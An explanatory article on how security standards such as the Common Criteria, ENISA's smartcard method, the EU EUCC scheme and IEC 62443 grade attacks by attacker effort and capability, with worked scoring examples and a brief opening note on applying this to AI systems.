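# Attack potential ratings and capability-based security levels, and whether they fit AI systems

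## Why some standards grade the attacker instead of the chance of attack

An attack potential rating grades an attack on a computer system by what the attacker would need: time, skill, knowledge of the target, access to it and equipment. A capability-based security level grades a system by the strongest attacker it should resist. Neither measures how often attacks happen. Three well-known standards use this approach: the Common Criteria for IT products such as smart cards and firewalls, IEC 62443 for industrial control systems, and ISO/SAE 21434 for road vehicles. More recently, the research organisation RAND proposed similar levels for protecting the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. The method is awkward to apply to AI because an AI system may be the attacker's tool, the target, the thing worth stealing, or the attacker itself.

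### Assurance standards and the people who apply them

An assurance standard specifies the evidence someone must produce before others rely on a claim about a product. The general part of Common Criteria (2022), the best-known such standard, defines assurance as grounds for confidence that a product meets its security requirements. Buyers want this evidence because many of them lack the expertise to judge whether a product's protective measures are sufficient (they would stop the threats if they worked as described) and correct (they work as described). They would rather not take the maker's word for it, so they order an evaluation.

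The Common Criteria's companion handbook for evaluators, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), divides the work among four parties. A sponsor commissions the evaluation. A developer makes the product and supplies design documents and other evidence. An evaluator examines the product, which the standard calls the target of evaluation (TOE), and reports its findings to an evaluation authority, which monitors the evaluator's work and issues the certificate. The sponsor and developer may be the same company, but the handbook otherwise requires a different body in each role to prevent undue influence. The product passes only if it meets every requirement.

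Licensed laboratories carry out the evaluations and national authorities certify the results, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022). By March 2021, the arrangement under which countries recognise one another's certificates had 31 members, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them.

A bank card illustrates the basic terms. The secret key inside the card's chip is an asset, meaning something the owner presumably values. A thief holding the card is a threat agent, and the threat is that the thief will do something harmful to the asset, such as reading out the key. Suppose the chip draws slightly more current when it handles a one than when it handles a zero. That weakness is a vulnerability, and the thief can exploit it, or make use of it, by measuring the current and working back to the key. Security specialists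 also call the procedure or code that does this an "exploit". The Common Criteria's examples of threat agents also include users who make honest mistakes, computer processes, and accidents.

Whether a vulnerability matters depends on who could use it, so the definitions take the expected attacker into account. Attack potential is the effort required to exploit a vulnerability. An exploitable vulnerability is one that somebody can use in the product's operating environment. A residual vulnerability is one that only an attacker with greater attack potential than the owner expects in that environment could use. A certified product may therefore have weaknesses that the laboratory found and recorded, but the certificate means that the expected attacker cannot use them.

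### Safety targets as rates

Engineers who guard against accidents set their targets differently. Functional safety covers equipment that must act correctly to keep people from harm, such as the sensor, controller and valve that relieve pressure in a chemical plant. Its basic standard is IEC 61508. The current second edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts the third in early 2027. The standard grades each protective function by a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions in continuous operation, each level is a band of dangerous failures per hour. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the bands for IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. The right-hand column converts them into years.

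| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) allows no failure target below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system, on the grounds that this is about the best anyone can currently achieve with fairly complex equipment.

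Engineers estimate these failure rates by pooling service records from many parts of the same type, since nobody can watch one valve for 11,400 years. Ten thousand sensors running for a year give 87.6 million hours of service. If the true rate is one failure per million hours, about 88 of them will fail, enough to estimate the rate fairly well. Engineers then add up the rates of the parts. Lundteigen and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic values: a pressure sensor that fails dangerously at 10⁻⁶ per hour, a logic unit at 10⁻⁷ and a valve at 3 × 10⁻⁶. If any one of the three can disable the function, the total is 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 28 years, which is in the SIL 1 band.

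The same arithmetic can start from the tolerable frequency of an accident and give the reliability the equipment needs. For protection that acts only when something goes wrong, the target may be a probability of failure per demand, and the engineer then has to know how often demands will come. The whitepaper uses the example of a drum that collects gas from a plant and must open to a flare when the pressure rises. The tolerable frequency of the hazardous event is once in 10,000 years, and a mechanical relief device backs up the electronic protection. With two demands a year, the electronic protection may fail on at most 5 demands in 1,000, which requires SIL 2. With twenty, the limit drops to 5 in 10,000, which requires SIL 3.

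All this depends on failures being random. Metal corrodes and electronics degrade whether or not anyone wants them to, and next year's sensors will wear out much as last year's did. Under the ISO definition reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, no one can be certain whether a given random failure will occur, but the rate of such failures may be predictable.

### Faults that are not random

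Failure rates are hard to apply to software even when no attacker is involved. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018) quotes a definition of a systematic failure as one that is linked deterministically to its cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation. Because the standard's random failures are all hardware failures, every software failure counts as systematic. For example, software that miscalculates the date on 29 February does so in every copy, every leap year, so running ten thousand copies side by side provides no more information than running one.

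*Random versus Systematic Failures*, a page by the consultancy exida, says the standards committees decided to include random failures in the probability calculation and leave out systematic ones. The IEC draft says the probability of systematic failure cannot in general be quantified, but it allows a developer who has met all the standard's requirements to claim the target rate. For a system that consists largely of software, a SIL is therefore partly a calculated rate and partly a statement that people followed a demanding process. The boundary between the two kinds of failure is also less clear than their definitions suggest. Morgan, writing to a mailing list of safety engineers, called the definitions mystifying and thought the one for random failure was incomplete, citing stray photons that flip a bit in memory.

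Still, a systematic fault without an attacker has something like a rate. The fault shows up when its triggering conditions occur, and they often occur at a fairly steady rate. For example, leap years follow the calendar, and running a plant for long enough gives some idea of how often it produces an unusual combination of sensor readings.

Deliberate failure removes even this. Most software vulnerabilities are systematic faults in the sense of IEC 61508, and an attacker finds the conditions that trigger them and creates those conditions on purpose. In the terms of the flare example, the attacker sets the demand rate. The attacker can trigger a fault today that would have surfaced by accident once in a century, and can trigger it again on every other machine that has it.

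### The argument for grading effort

The IEC draft requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but refers them to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 series for the security requirements themselves. The argument against estimating a rate of successful attack and adding it to the rate of breakdown has four premises.

1. Attackers choose the weakest point. Wear strikes each component at that component's own rate, so the sum over components means something. An attacker tries the doors and goes through the one that is open. Good figures for nine parts of a system say little if the tenth gives way easily.

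2. Attackers adapt to defences. Fitting a second sensor does not make the first one fail in a new way. Fitting a better lock does send burglars to the window. The defence changes the behaviour that produced the earlier figures, so a rate from before the change is a poor guide to the rate after it.

3. Attackers repeat what works. Two valves in different plants wear out more or less independently. Two copies of the same program fall to the same exploit, and once the method is public, people who could never have found it can use it. Successful attacks on a product may number zero for five years and thousands in the sixth.

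4. Attacks leave no stable record from which to project. This follows in part from the other three, since the people, the methods and the targets keep changing. Victims also keep quiet, or never notice that someone has copied their data. And a new product has no history at all, which is exactly when a buyer wants to know whether to trust it.

These premises imply that nobody can estimate how often attacks will succeed the way engineers estimate how often equipment will break down. But a laboratory can measure the effort an attack requires. For example, it can buy some chips of a certain type and time how long two specialists with an oscilloscope take to extract the key. The result depends on the chip and the techniques available at the time, so the laboratory needs no sample of real attackers. A standard whose grades must be backed by tests will therefore grade effort. The fourth premise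 is the easiest to dispute, since banks and insurers do keep usable figures on common fraud, but it is strongest for rare attacks by skilled people.

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), a technical report on the 2022 revision of the Common Criteria, describes such a test. In what it calls the attack-based approach, the evaluator plays the attacker for a limited time. The evaluator lists possible flaws in the product, using the design documents, the results of ordinary testing and published research, then tries to find out whether each one is present and usable. There is no fixed list of tests. If researchers publish a new attack in March, an evaluation in April should include it, and a developer cannot foresee everything the laboratory will try.

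The revision also allows an alternative, the specification-based approach, in which a community of buyers, makers and authorities agrees on the tests in advance and the laboratory performs only those. This makes results easier to compare and less dependent on the evaluator's personal judgement. The drawback, which the ISO/IEC report acknowledges, is that a newly relevant attack goes untested if it is missing from the list. This is a serious drawback against opponents who adapt. A fixed list can establish that a product withstands certain known attacks, but it does not measure how much effort a determined attacker would need, because the evaluators are not free to try attacks outside the list.

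Under Common Criteria, the risk to an asset still depends on how likely a threat is to materialise and how much damage it would do. But evaluators take the list of threats a product must counter as given, and the standard doesn't cover how that list is drawn up. The owner decides which attacker to worry about, and the laboratory reports whether the product resists that attacker. It is less clear whether the owner can infer anything about likelihood from a grade of effort.

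### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

Security standards came to grade the attacker gradually. The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book, sorted systems into seven classes, from D up to A1, according to their security features and the rigour of their design. It left the attacker implicit. In 1991 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom issued a joint scheme, ITSEC, which rated the strength of a product's security mechanisms as basic, medium or high, in effect a scale of attacker capability. Basic strength protected against accidental subversion but could be defeated by a knowledgeable attacker. Medium strength protected against attackers with limited opportunities or resources, and high strength could be overcome only by attackers with a great deal of expertise, opportunity and resources.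 Sun and colleagues date the Common Criteria to 1994, when the governments of the four European countries, the United States and Canada set out to merge the Orange Book, ITSEC and a Canadian counterpart so that makers would no longer need several evaluations for one product. ISO and IEC publish the result as ISO/IEC 15408. The newest version of its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), mostly tidies the terminology and corrects mistakes. Its introduction warns buyers that an evaluation is meaningful only for the security properties and methods it covered.

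## Attack potential in the Common Criteria

When a laboratory working under the Common Criteria finds an attack that succeeds, its evaluators measure the effort the attack requires by scoring it on five factors and adding up the points. They then check whether the total is high enough for the level of resistance the developer claimed. The method is in Annex B of the Common Criteria handbook for evaluators. ISO/SAE 21434, the road-vehicle standard, adopts the same five factors.

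The claimed level comes from a family of requirements called AVA_VAN (vulnerability assessment, vulnerability analysis). A product at AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2 must withstand an attacker with Basic attack potential. The required resistance rises to Enhanced-Basic attack potential at AVA_VAN.3, Moderate at AVA_VAN.4 and High at AVA_VAN.5.

The attacker is the same at levels 1 and 2, but the laboratory searches more thoroughly for vulnerabilities at level 2. At AVA_VAN.1 the evaluators survey known vulnerabilities, and at AVA_VAN.2 they add their own unstructured analysis. At AVA_VAN.3 they concentrate on parts of the design that worried them during the rest of the evaluation, and at the top two levels they work through all the evidence using a plan written in advance. Under the handbook, evaluators are expected to read security mailing lists and bulletins at levels 1 and 2, and also conference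 papers and university theses from level 3 upwards. An AVA_VAN.2 evaluation could therefore miss an attack described only in a doctoral thesis, even if the evaluators made no mistakes.

### The five factors

Elapsed time covers finding a possible weakness, developing an attack method and carrying out the attack. Expertise means general skill. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also knows the algorithms, hardware and attack methods, including how to devise new attacks. Three proficient people are still rated as proficient, and evaluators use the grade "multiple experts" only when different steps need expert skill in quite separate fields, such as cryptography and the manipulation of hardware.

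Knowledge of the product means knowledge of its specific design, and it is graded by how closely the developer guards that information. The developer shares restricted information with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive information only with certain internal teams, and critical information only with a few individuals.

Window of opportunity is the access an attack needs. Access is easy if the attacker needs the product for less than a day and uses up fewer than ten samples, moderate if the attacker needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples, and difficult beyond that. A grade of "none" rules the attack out, so it carries no points. For example, if the owner changes a key every week and the attack takes two weeks, the attack is useless however skilled the attacker is.

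Standard equipment, such as a debugger or a simple script from the internet, is easy for anyone to get. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire. The handbook's examples are a few hundred PCs linked over the internet and tools for measuring power consumption. Bespoke equipment is very expensive, specially made, or so specialised that suppliers control who gets it.

| Factor | Levels, with points in brackets |
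| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 2 weeks (2), 1 month (4), 2 months (7), 3 months (10), 4 months (13), 5 months (15), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
| Expertise | layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the product | public (0), restricted (3), sensitive (7), critical (11) |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10), none (attack ruled out) |
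| Equipment | standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

The highest possible total is 57, but every total from 25 up is in the same top band. Time counts heavily toward the total. An attack that takes seven months earns 19 points for time alone, so it is one point short of the High band, which starts at 20, even if an amateur can carry it out with free tools and a public manual.

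The handbook acknowledges that the factors are not independent. An attacker with more skill or better equipment can need less time, and one using a tool that experts have written and given away can need less skill. Evaluators may also choose values between those in the table, such as 2 or 3 points for twenty samples instead of 1 or 4. The handbook calls its numbers "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them to the type of product, under guidance from the evaluation authority. It does not derive the numbers from attack data, and whether such points can meaningfully be added is open to dispute.

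### From points to pass or fail

The evaluators first estimate on paper the points for each way someone might attack the product where its owner will use it, then run penetration tests where they need to confirm or disprove the estimate. They set aside the attacks that failed and look up each successful attack in a second table.

| Total points | Attack potential the attack requires | AVA_VAN levels the product still meets | AVA_VAN levels it fails |
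| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 9 | Basic | none | 1 to 5 |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 20 to 24 | High | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| 25 and above | Beyond High | 1 to 5 | none |

A product fails if even one successful attack is within the means of the attacker it is claimed to resist. In the handbook's example, a developer claims AVA_VAN.5 and an attack rated at 21 points succeeds. The product fails because the table puts 21 points within the means of a High attacker. The successful attack with the lowest rating therefore decides the result, however many others the product withstood.

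Suppose a laboratory is testing the unit that controls the doors of an office building and finds a way to extract the key stored in it. The attack takes an expert (6 points) up to two weeks (2). It depends on technical documents that the maker gives to installers under a non-disclosure agreement, so the knowledge is restricted (3). The attacker needs the unit for only a few hours, so access is easy (1). The measuring equipment is specialised (4). The total is 16, which is in the Moderate band, so the unit passes AVA_VAN.3 but fails AVA_VAN.4.

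Terms such as Moderate are easy to misread because they have two uses. In the points system they rate the effort an attack needs, and in an AVA_VAN level they describe the attacker the product must resist. A Moderate attacker can carry out an attack that needs Moderate effort. If that is the easiest attack on a product, the product resists attackers only up to Enhanced-Basic, one step lower.

Small changes to the example alter the result. If an installer puts the documents on the internet, the 3 points for restricted knowledge disappear, the total drops to 13 and the unit no longer passes AVA_VAN.3, even though the unit itself is unchanged. If the maker had shared the documents with only a few of its own teams, they would have been worth 7 points, and the total of 20 would have been enough for AVA_VAN.4. Anything that makes expertise easier to obtain, including AI, also lowers the total.

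The handbook gives an example at the bottom of the scale. Users of a system choose a pass number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. In the worst case they all choose four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. The system locks a terminal after six wrong entries, but it resets the count often enough to allow about one guess a minute. On average a guesser needs 2,513 minutes, or about 42 hours. The handbook scores this attack at 1 point and rates it below Basic. Neither result quite matches the handbook's tables, in which an attack lasting several days with easy access scores 2, and Basic starts at 0. The system fails every level either way, because any successful attack worth fewer than 10 points is enough to fail it.

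Developers can also use the table in reverse to choose a level. They score each attack the product must withstand and take the highest result. If the highest result is Moderate, the product needs AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

### Residual vulnerabilities and other omissions

The door unit can carry an AVA_VAN.3 certificate even though the laboratory knows how to extract its key, because the weakness counts as a residual vulnerability. At AVA_VAN.5, residual vulnerabilities should be exploitable only by attackers whose potential is beyond High. The risk also depends on where the owner uses the device. A weakness that takes two undisturbed weeks with the device to exploit is harmless in a building with regular patrols, but not if anyone can buy the device or reach it over a network.

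According to *Scheme Note 22* (2020) from CSEC, the Swedish certification body, evaluators need to report only the residual vulnerabilities that require an attack potential one category above the level being tested. In an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, those are the ones that need Enhanced-Basic potential. CSEC's reason is that evaluators tend to disregard attacks two or more categories too hard, and often don't recognise them as potential vulnerabilities at all. A short list of residual vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence about how a product would fare against a much stronger attacker.

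The findings also go out of date, so CSEC asks for a fresh search of public vulnerability databases if more than 30 days pass between the vulnerability assessment and the final report. Whoever maintains the product is responsible for dealing with flaws that researchers publish after certification.

The handbook defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the points table has no row for motivation. The handbook considers three things motivation might indicate: how likely an attack is, how valuable the asset is, and how much skill and money the attacker will commit. It finds that nobody can derive a probability of attack from motivation except at the two extremes, and that an asset's value is too subjective to measure motivation by. The developer therefore accounts for motivation earlier, when deciding which attacker to plan for.

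A pass under AVA_VAN does not cover weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm itself; the evaluators check only that the developer has implemented the algorithm correctly. The basic model also leaves out attacks that depend on unlikely chance events, though an evaluator may cite luck as a reason to depart from the calculated rating. The handbook also warns that vulnerabilities which each look hard to exploit may together deserve a lower rating, because one can make another easier to exploit.

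The point tables have been stable. Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects cross-references in Annex B but doesn't change the scores. It also shows which AVA_VAN level belongs to each evaluation assurance level (EAL). EALs are standard packages of requirements, numbered from 1 to 7, that many certificates quote. EAL1 includes AVA_VAN.1, EAL2 and EAL3 include AVA_VAN.2, EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4, and only EAL6 and EAL7 include AVA_VAN.5. An EAL4 product therefore need only withstand an Enhanced-Basic attacker, unless the developer has added a higher AVA_VAN level, which the rules permit.

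The handbook is also published as an international standard, ISO/IEC 18045, and the Maintenance Board found no difference in content between the two 2022 versions. ISO/IEC issued a fourth edition in May 2026, and the European standards body CEN published it as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 18045:2026, on 26 May. In the 2024 draft of the fourth edition, the annex on vulnerability assessment was still informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

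### Identification and exploitation in smartcards

The general method gives one score to the whole attack. But smartcard issuers, such as banks, hand out millions of identical cards, so they need to know both how hard it is to break the first card and how hard it is to break the next one once somebody has published instructions.

The smartcard method therefore scores every attack twice, once for identification and once for exploitation, and evaluators add the two scores. Identification is the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds, and it ends with a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the work of repeating the attack on another card, assuming that a different person does this using the script. The method's current text is *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adapted from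 an older document by European certification authorities and the smartcard industry.

| Factor | Levels, with points for identification / exploitation |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | under 1 hour (0/0), 1 day (1/3), 1 week (2/4), 1 month (3/6); over 1 month (5/8), over 4 months (6/10) |
| Expertise | layman (0/0), proficient (2/2), expert (5/4), multiple experts (7/6) |
| Knowledge of the product | public (0/0), restricted (2/2), sensitive (4/3), critical (6/5), and a still stricter grade called critical+ (9/not practical) |
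| Access, as number of samples | under 10 (0/0), under 30 (1/2), under 100 (2/4), over 100 (3/6) |
| Equipment | none (0/0), standard (1/2), specialised (3/4), bespoke (5/6), multiple bespoke (7/8) |
| Special test samples | public or not needed (0), restricted (2), sensitive (5), critical (9); identification only |

Time spent on exploitation scores more points than the same time spent on identification, because cards are better protected when an attacker must repeat a day's work for each one than when somebody has to do it only once.

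Another invented example shows the effect of the script. An expert (5) spends just under a month (3) breaking a card, using restricted documents (2), a handful of cards (0) and specialised equipment (3). This work gives an identification score of 13, which is the same in all three cases that follow. If the script were no help, the next attacker would also need most of a month (6), expert skill (4) and the same equipment (4), adding 14 for a total of 27. The documents add no points for the second attacker because ENISA does not let evaluators count information from the identification phase again. If the script records exactly where and when to act, so that a proficient person (2) can repeat the attack in a day (3) with the same equipment (4), the exploitation score falls to 9 and the total to 22. If the script lets a layman with a PC finish within the hour, the exploitation score is only 2,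 for standard equipment, and the total is 15.

The rating method assumes that the first attacker shares everything, even if nothing has been published. ENISA describes this as the worst case and admits that it is not always realistic, since rival criminal gangs have reasons to keep a profitable attack to themselves. In the extreme case, identification reveals a master key that every card shares, so exploitation takes no further work and earns no points.

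The bands differ from the general ones, and so does their meaning. In the handbook, the name of a band is the potential an attack requires. In ENISA's table, it is the attacker the card resists. A total of 16 to 20 means that the card resists Basic attackers, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. Anything up to 15 gets no rating. The two scales are easier to compare by the lowest score a successful attack may have without failing the product:

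| Level | Attacker to resist | General method | Smartcard method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | Basic | 10 | 16 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 | 21 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 | 25 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 | 31 |

The hypothetical card meets AVA_VAN.4 if the script is useless, AVA_VAN.3 if the script is good, and no level if a layman can follow the script.

Other changes reflect that an attacker can buy a card and take it home. The number of samples replaces the window of opportunity. Equipment categories have price limits: standard equipment costs up to €10,000, specialised equipment up to €200,000, and bespoke equipment more than that. The last row of the points table covers chips on which the laboratory can switch off protections or set the secret key itself, which speeds up testing. Evaluators normally score an attack both with and without such samples and keep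 the lower figure. They award more points when the developer controls these samples more tightly, because a real attacker would have to steal them or find an accomplice.

These scores involve a lot of estimation. ENISA puts the testing of a new chip for AVA_VAN.5 at about three person-months and thinks it unlikely that evaluators will spend more than three months attacking. Evaluators therefore extrapolate longer times, and they can give the top time grade only when measurements support it. They also often estimate exploitation without carrying it out in full. The developer can challenge any value before certification, and the certification body decides if the developer and evaluators can't agree.

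A smart card's score can fall without any change to the card. When a laboratory invents a new kind of attack, the time and skill it took to develop count towards identification until a date set by the certification authorities. After that, evaluators treat the technique as known and no longer award points for inventing it. The price limits and equipment lists also need regular revision as tools get cheaper. High-end graphics cards are already on the list of standard equipment.

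### What "high" means in European law

The EU's certification scheme, EUCC, puts AVA_VAN into legislation. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482 (EUR-Lex, 2025) defines an AVA_VAN level by how much evaluation work was done to determine a product's resistance. Under Article 4, certification bodies issue certificates at assurance level "substantial", which covers AVA_VAN.1 and 2, or "high", which covers AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5.

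A product with an EU certificate at "high" may thus have been tested only against an Enhanced-Basic attacker. In the Common Criteria, only AVA_VAN.5 involves a High attacker. The door unit from the earlier example, which an expert could break in two weeks, could qualify as "high" in the EU's sense. A buyer has to check the AVA_VAN number to learn which attacker the laboratory tested against. The regulation includes one safeguard against choosing too low a level. Under a recital on EUR-Lex, applicants should document the product's intended use and the associated risks so that the certification body can judge whether the level is suitable.

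ENISA's scoring documents become binding when the Commission lists them in the regulation. It listed the 2023 smartcard version in January 2024. Member states' certification authorities endorsed the current version in March 2025, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the provisions on these documents that December.

A companion text, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), covers products such as tachographs and hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes in which banks keep keys. It uses a third set of point values, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which table it came from. An expert adds 6 points in the general handbook, 5 and 4 in the two phases for smartcards, and 2 and 3 for security boxes. The security-box text also specifies how to count time, which the smartcard text leaves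 open. A day is eight hours, and evaluators divide the hours a machine runs unattended by three, since a computer can work around the clock.

### Remote attacks and chains of flaws

The smartcard tables are now used well beyond smartcards. GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure chips and the software on them, uses the tables to rate attacks on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a phone's main processor that handle keys, payments and copy-protected video. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs GlobalPlatform's expert group on attacks, argued in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that people apply the tables in places they were never intended for because few other accepted methods exist.

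The objections follow from how phones differ from smartcards. Many smartcards hold keys that they share with a whole class of cards, so one loss can be catastrophic. A phone usually has its own keys, and breaking one does little harm unless the method makes it easy to break others. Phones are also online, so their makers worry mostly about remote attacks, for which it doesn't matter how many samples are destroyed or how hard it is to remove a chip from its package. Phones also receive regular updates, unlike many cards. The tables give little help with software-only products, for which the cost of laboratory equipment hardly matters. ENISA partly accepts this last objection in the security-box document, where it promises advice on rating software attacks in a future revision.

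The most telling objection concerns attacks that combine several flaws. Successful remote attacks on trusted execution environments are rare, according to O’Donoghue, and almost all of them exploit more than one vulnerability. The worked example is a published attack on Qualcomm's trusted execution environment that needed four. Taken one at a time, each flaw scores only 6 to 8 points for identification, on the basis of a week or a month of work by one expert with one device and standard equipment. (ENISA's current table gives 8 or 9 for those inputs.)

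Neither obvious way of combining the four scores is satisfactory. Adding them gives 24 to 32 points before exploitation, which could be enough to rate the product as resistant to High attackers. But that counts the same expert and equipment four times, which is why the security-box document forbids it. Both ENISA documents require evaluators to score the whole attack once. If each flaw took a month, identification scores 11 points, with 5 for about four months of work, 5 for one expert and 1 for standard equipment. By ENISA's table, finding and linking four flaws is then worth only two points more than finding one. If the result is a program that a layman can run in minutes, exploitation adds 2 points, the total is 13, and the product gets no rating.

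That harsh result is partly reasonable, because once the program is in circulation, the effort that went into writing it no longer protects anyone whose phone still has the flaws. But if the maker repairs even one of the four flaws, the chain may break and the program may stop working on updated phones. The smartcard method was built for products that are hard to update, and its ratings don't account for such repairs. GlobalPlatform's members include companies that make these products and would benefit from a more generous scale, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on their interests.

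GlobalPlatform is working on levels for software attacks that describe what the attacker knows about the target and how long the attacker works on it. So far they are descriptions without points:

| Level of attack to resist | Attacker's knowledge of the target and time | Typical work | Flaws such an attacker finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | little knowledge, limited time | basic code analysis, basic automated testing with malformed input, public tools | obvious ones |
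| Medium | significant knowledge, limited time | more advanced analysis and testing, home-made or adapted tools | those that require a good understanding of how the product is built |
| Advanced | high knowledge, significant time | deeper analysis, development of new tools | those that require a deep understanding of how the product is built |

The group distinguishes general skill in software analysis from experience with a particular maker's products more clearly than the existing tables do. Much is still undecided, including whether a rating should include conditions outside the attacker's control, such as needing the victim to open a file. O'Donoghue suggests that some of these conditions affect an attack's probability more than its difficulty. The group also plans a catalogue of attacks and a way to rate flaws that the laboratory cannot show to be exploitable. The presentation lists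 AI agents as a new topic under the time factor.

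## Security levels in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for securing industrial automation and control systems. Such a system includes the sensors, controllers, operator screens and networks that run a plant, and the people and procedures that operate it. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the IEC develop the series together and publish identical technical content. Each security level describes an attacker, as an AVA_VAN level does, but it also determines which functions the system must have.

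The committee first considered using ordinary IT standards. According to *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), the committee found them insufficient because an attack on a plant can kill people or damage the environment, while an attack on an office network mostly causes financial and privacy losses. The series began in the process industries and has since spread to building automation, medical devices and transport.

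The overview gives these definitions of the four IEC security levels (IEC SLs):

| IEC SL | Violation to protect against | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | intentional | simple | low | generic | low |
| 3 | intentional | sophisticated | moderate | specific to industrial control | moderate |
| 4 | intentional | sophisticated | extended | specific to industrial control | high |

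Level 0 means no requirements. Level 1 covers events with no real attacker, such as an operator opening the wrong screen and changing a setting there. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in the attacker's resources and motivation. The definitions give no figures for either, so they have no equivalent of the weeks, samples and euros in the Common Criteria tables.

The four attributes also rise together from level to level, so some attackers don't fit any single level. For example, a disgruntled engineer with thorough knowledge of the plant, a strong desire to harm it and no budget has the skills of level 3, the motivation of level 4 and the resources of level 2. The Common Criteria handbook can handle such a mixture because it scores its factors separately, although it does not score motivation.

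### Zones, conduits and three uses of a level

A plant rarely needs the same protection everywhere, so its owner divides it into separate zones, which also limits how far an intruder can get. A zone is a group of assets that share security needs, for example because they are equally critical or are in the same building. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connects zones and has its own security requirements. Part 3-2, on risk assessment, requires or recommends separating business systems from control systems, and also separating safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect through external networks.

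The owner then sets a level for each zone and conduit under seven headings, which the series calls foundational requirements:

| Foundational requirement | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Identification and authentication control | establishing who or what is asking for access |
| 2. Use control | limiting users to the actions they have permission for |
| 3. System integrity | preventing unauthorised changes |
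| 4. Data confidentiality | keeping information from outsiders |
| 5. Restricted data flow | dividing networks and limiting traffic between them |
| 6. Timely response to events | recording and reporting violations |
| 7. Resource availability | keeping essential functions running |

The full rating is therefore a vector of seven numbers. IEC gives (2, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0) as a possible result for a zone. The 0 in fourth place means the owner does not need to keep the zone's data secret.

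The same scale has three uses. The target level is what the owner wants for a zone. The capability level is what a product can provide when properly installed and configured, without help from other equipment. The achieved level is what the finished installation actually provides. The owner uses the target level to choose products by their capability levels, then compares the achieved level with the target after installation.

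These levels cover only technical functions. The series rates people and procedures on a separate four-step maturity scale, because a plant can have good equipment but operate it badly. In March, IEC (2025) published a specification on protecting systems in operation, and in December ISA announced its own report on the subject.

### How a level becomes a list of functions

Part 3-3 lists the requirements for whole control systems and part 4-2 those for components, such as a controller or a network switch. Each entry consists of a base requirement and, in many cases, enhancements that apply only from a higher level up. For the authentication of human users, the example worksheets in ISAGCA's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021) show these steps:

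| IEC SL | Whole system | Single component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | identify and authenticate all human users | identify and authenticate all human users |
| 2 | also identify each user uniquely | also identify each user uniquely |
| 3 | also require more than one proof of identity over untrusted networks | also support more than one proof of identity for all human access |
| 4 | also require more than one proof of identity over every network | nothing further |

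At level 1, a whole shift can share one "operator" account. The login keeps out passers-by, but the records cannot show which operator changed a setting. Level 2 requires a separate account for each person, so the plant can trace an action to an individual and remove access for one employee who has left. Level 3 also requires something like a one-time code or a fingerprint from anyone logging in over an untrusted network, so a stolen password is not enough. Level 4 extends this requirement to the plant's own network, where an intruder may already be.

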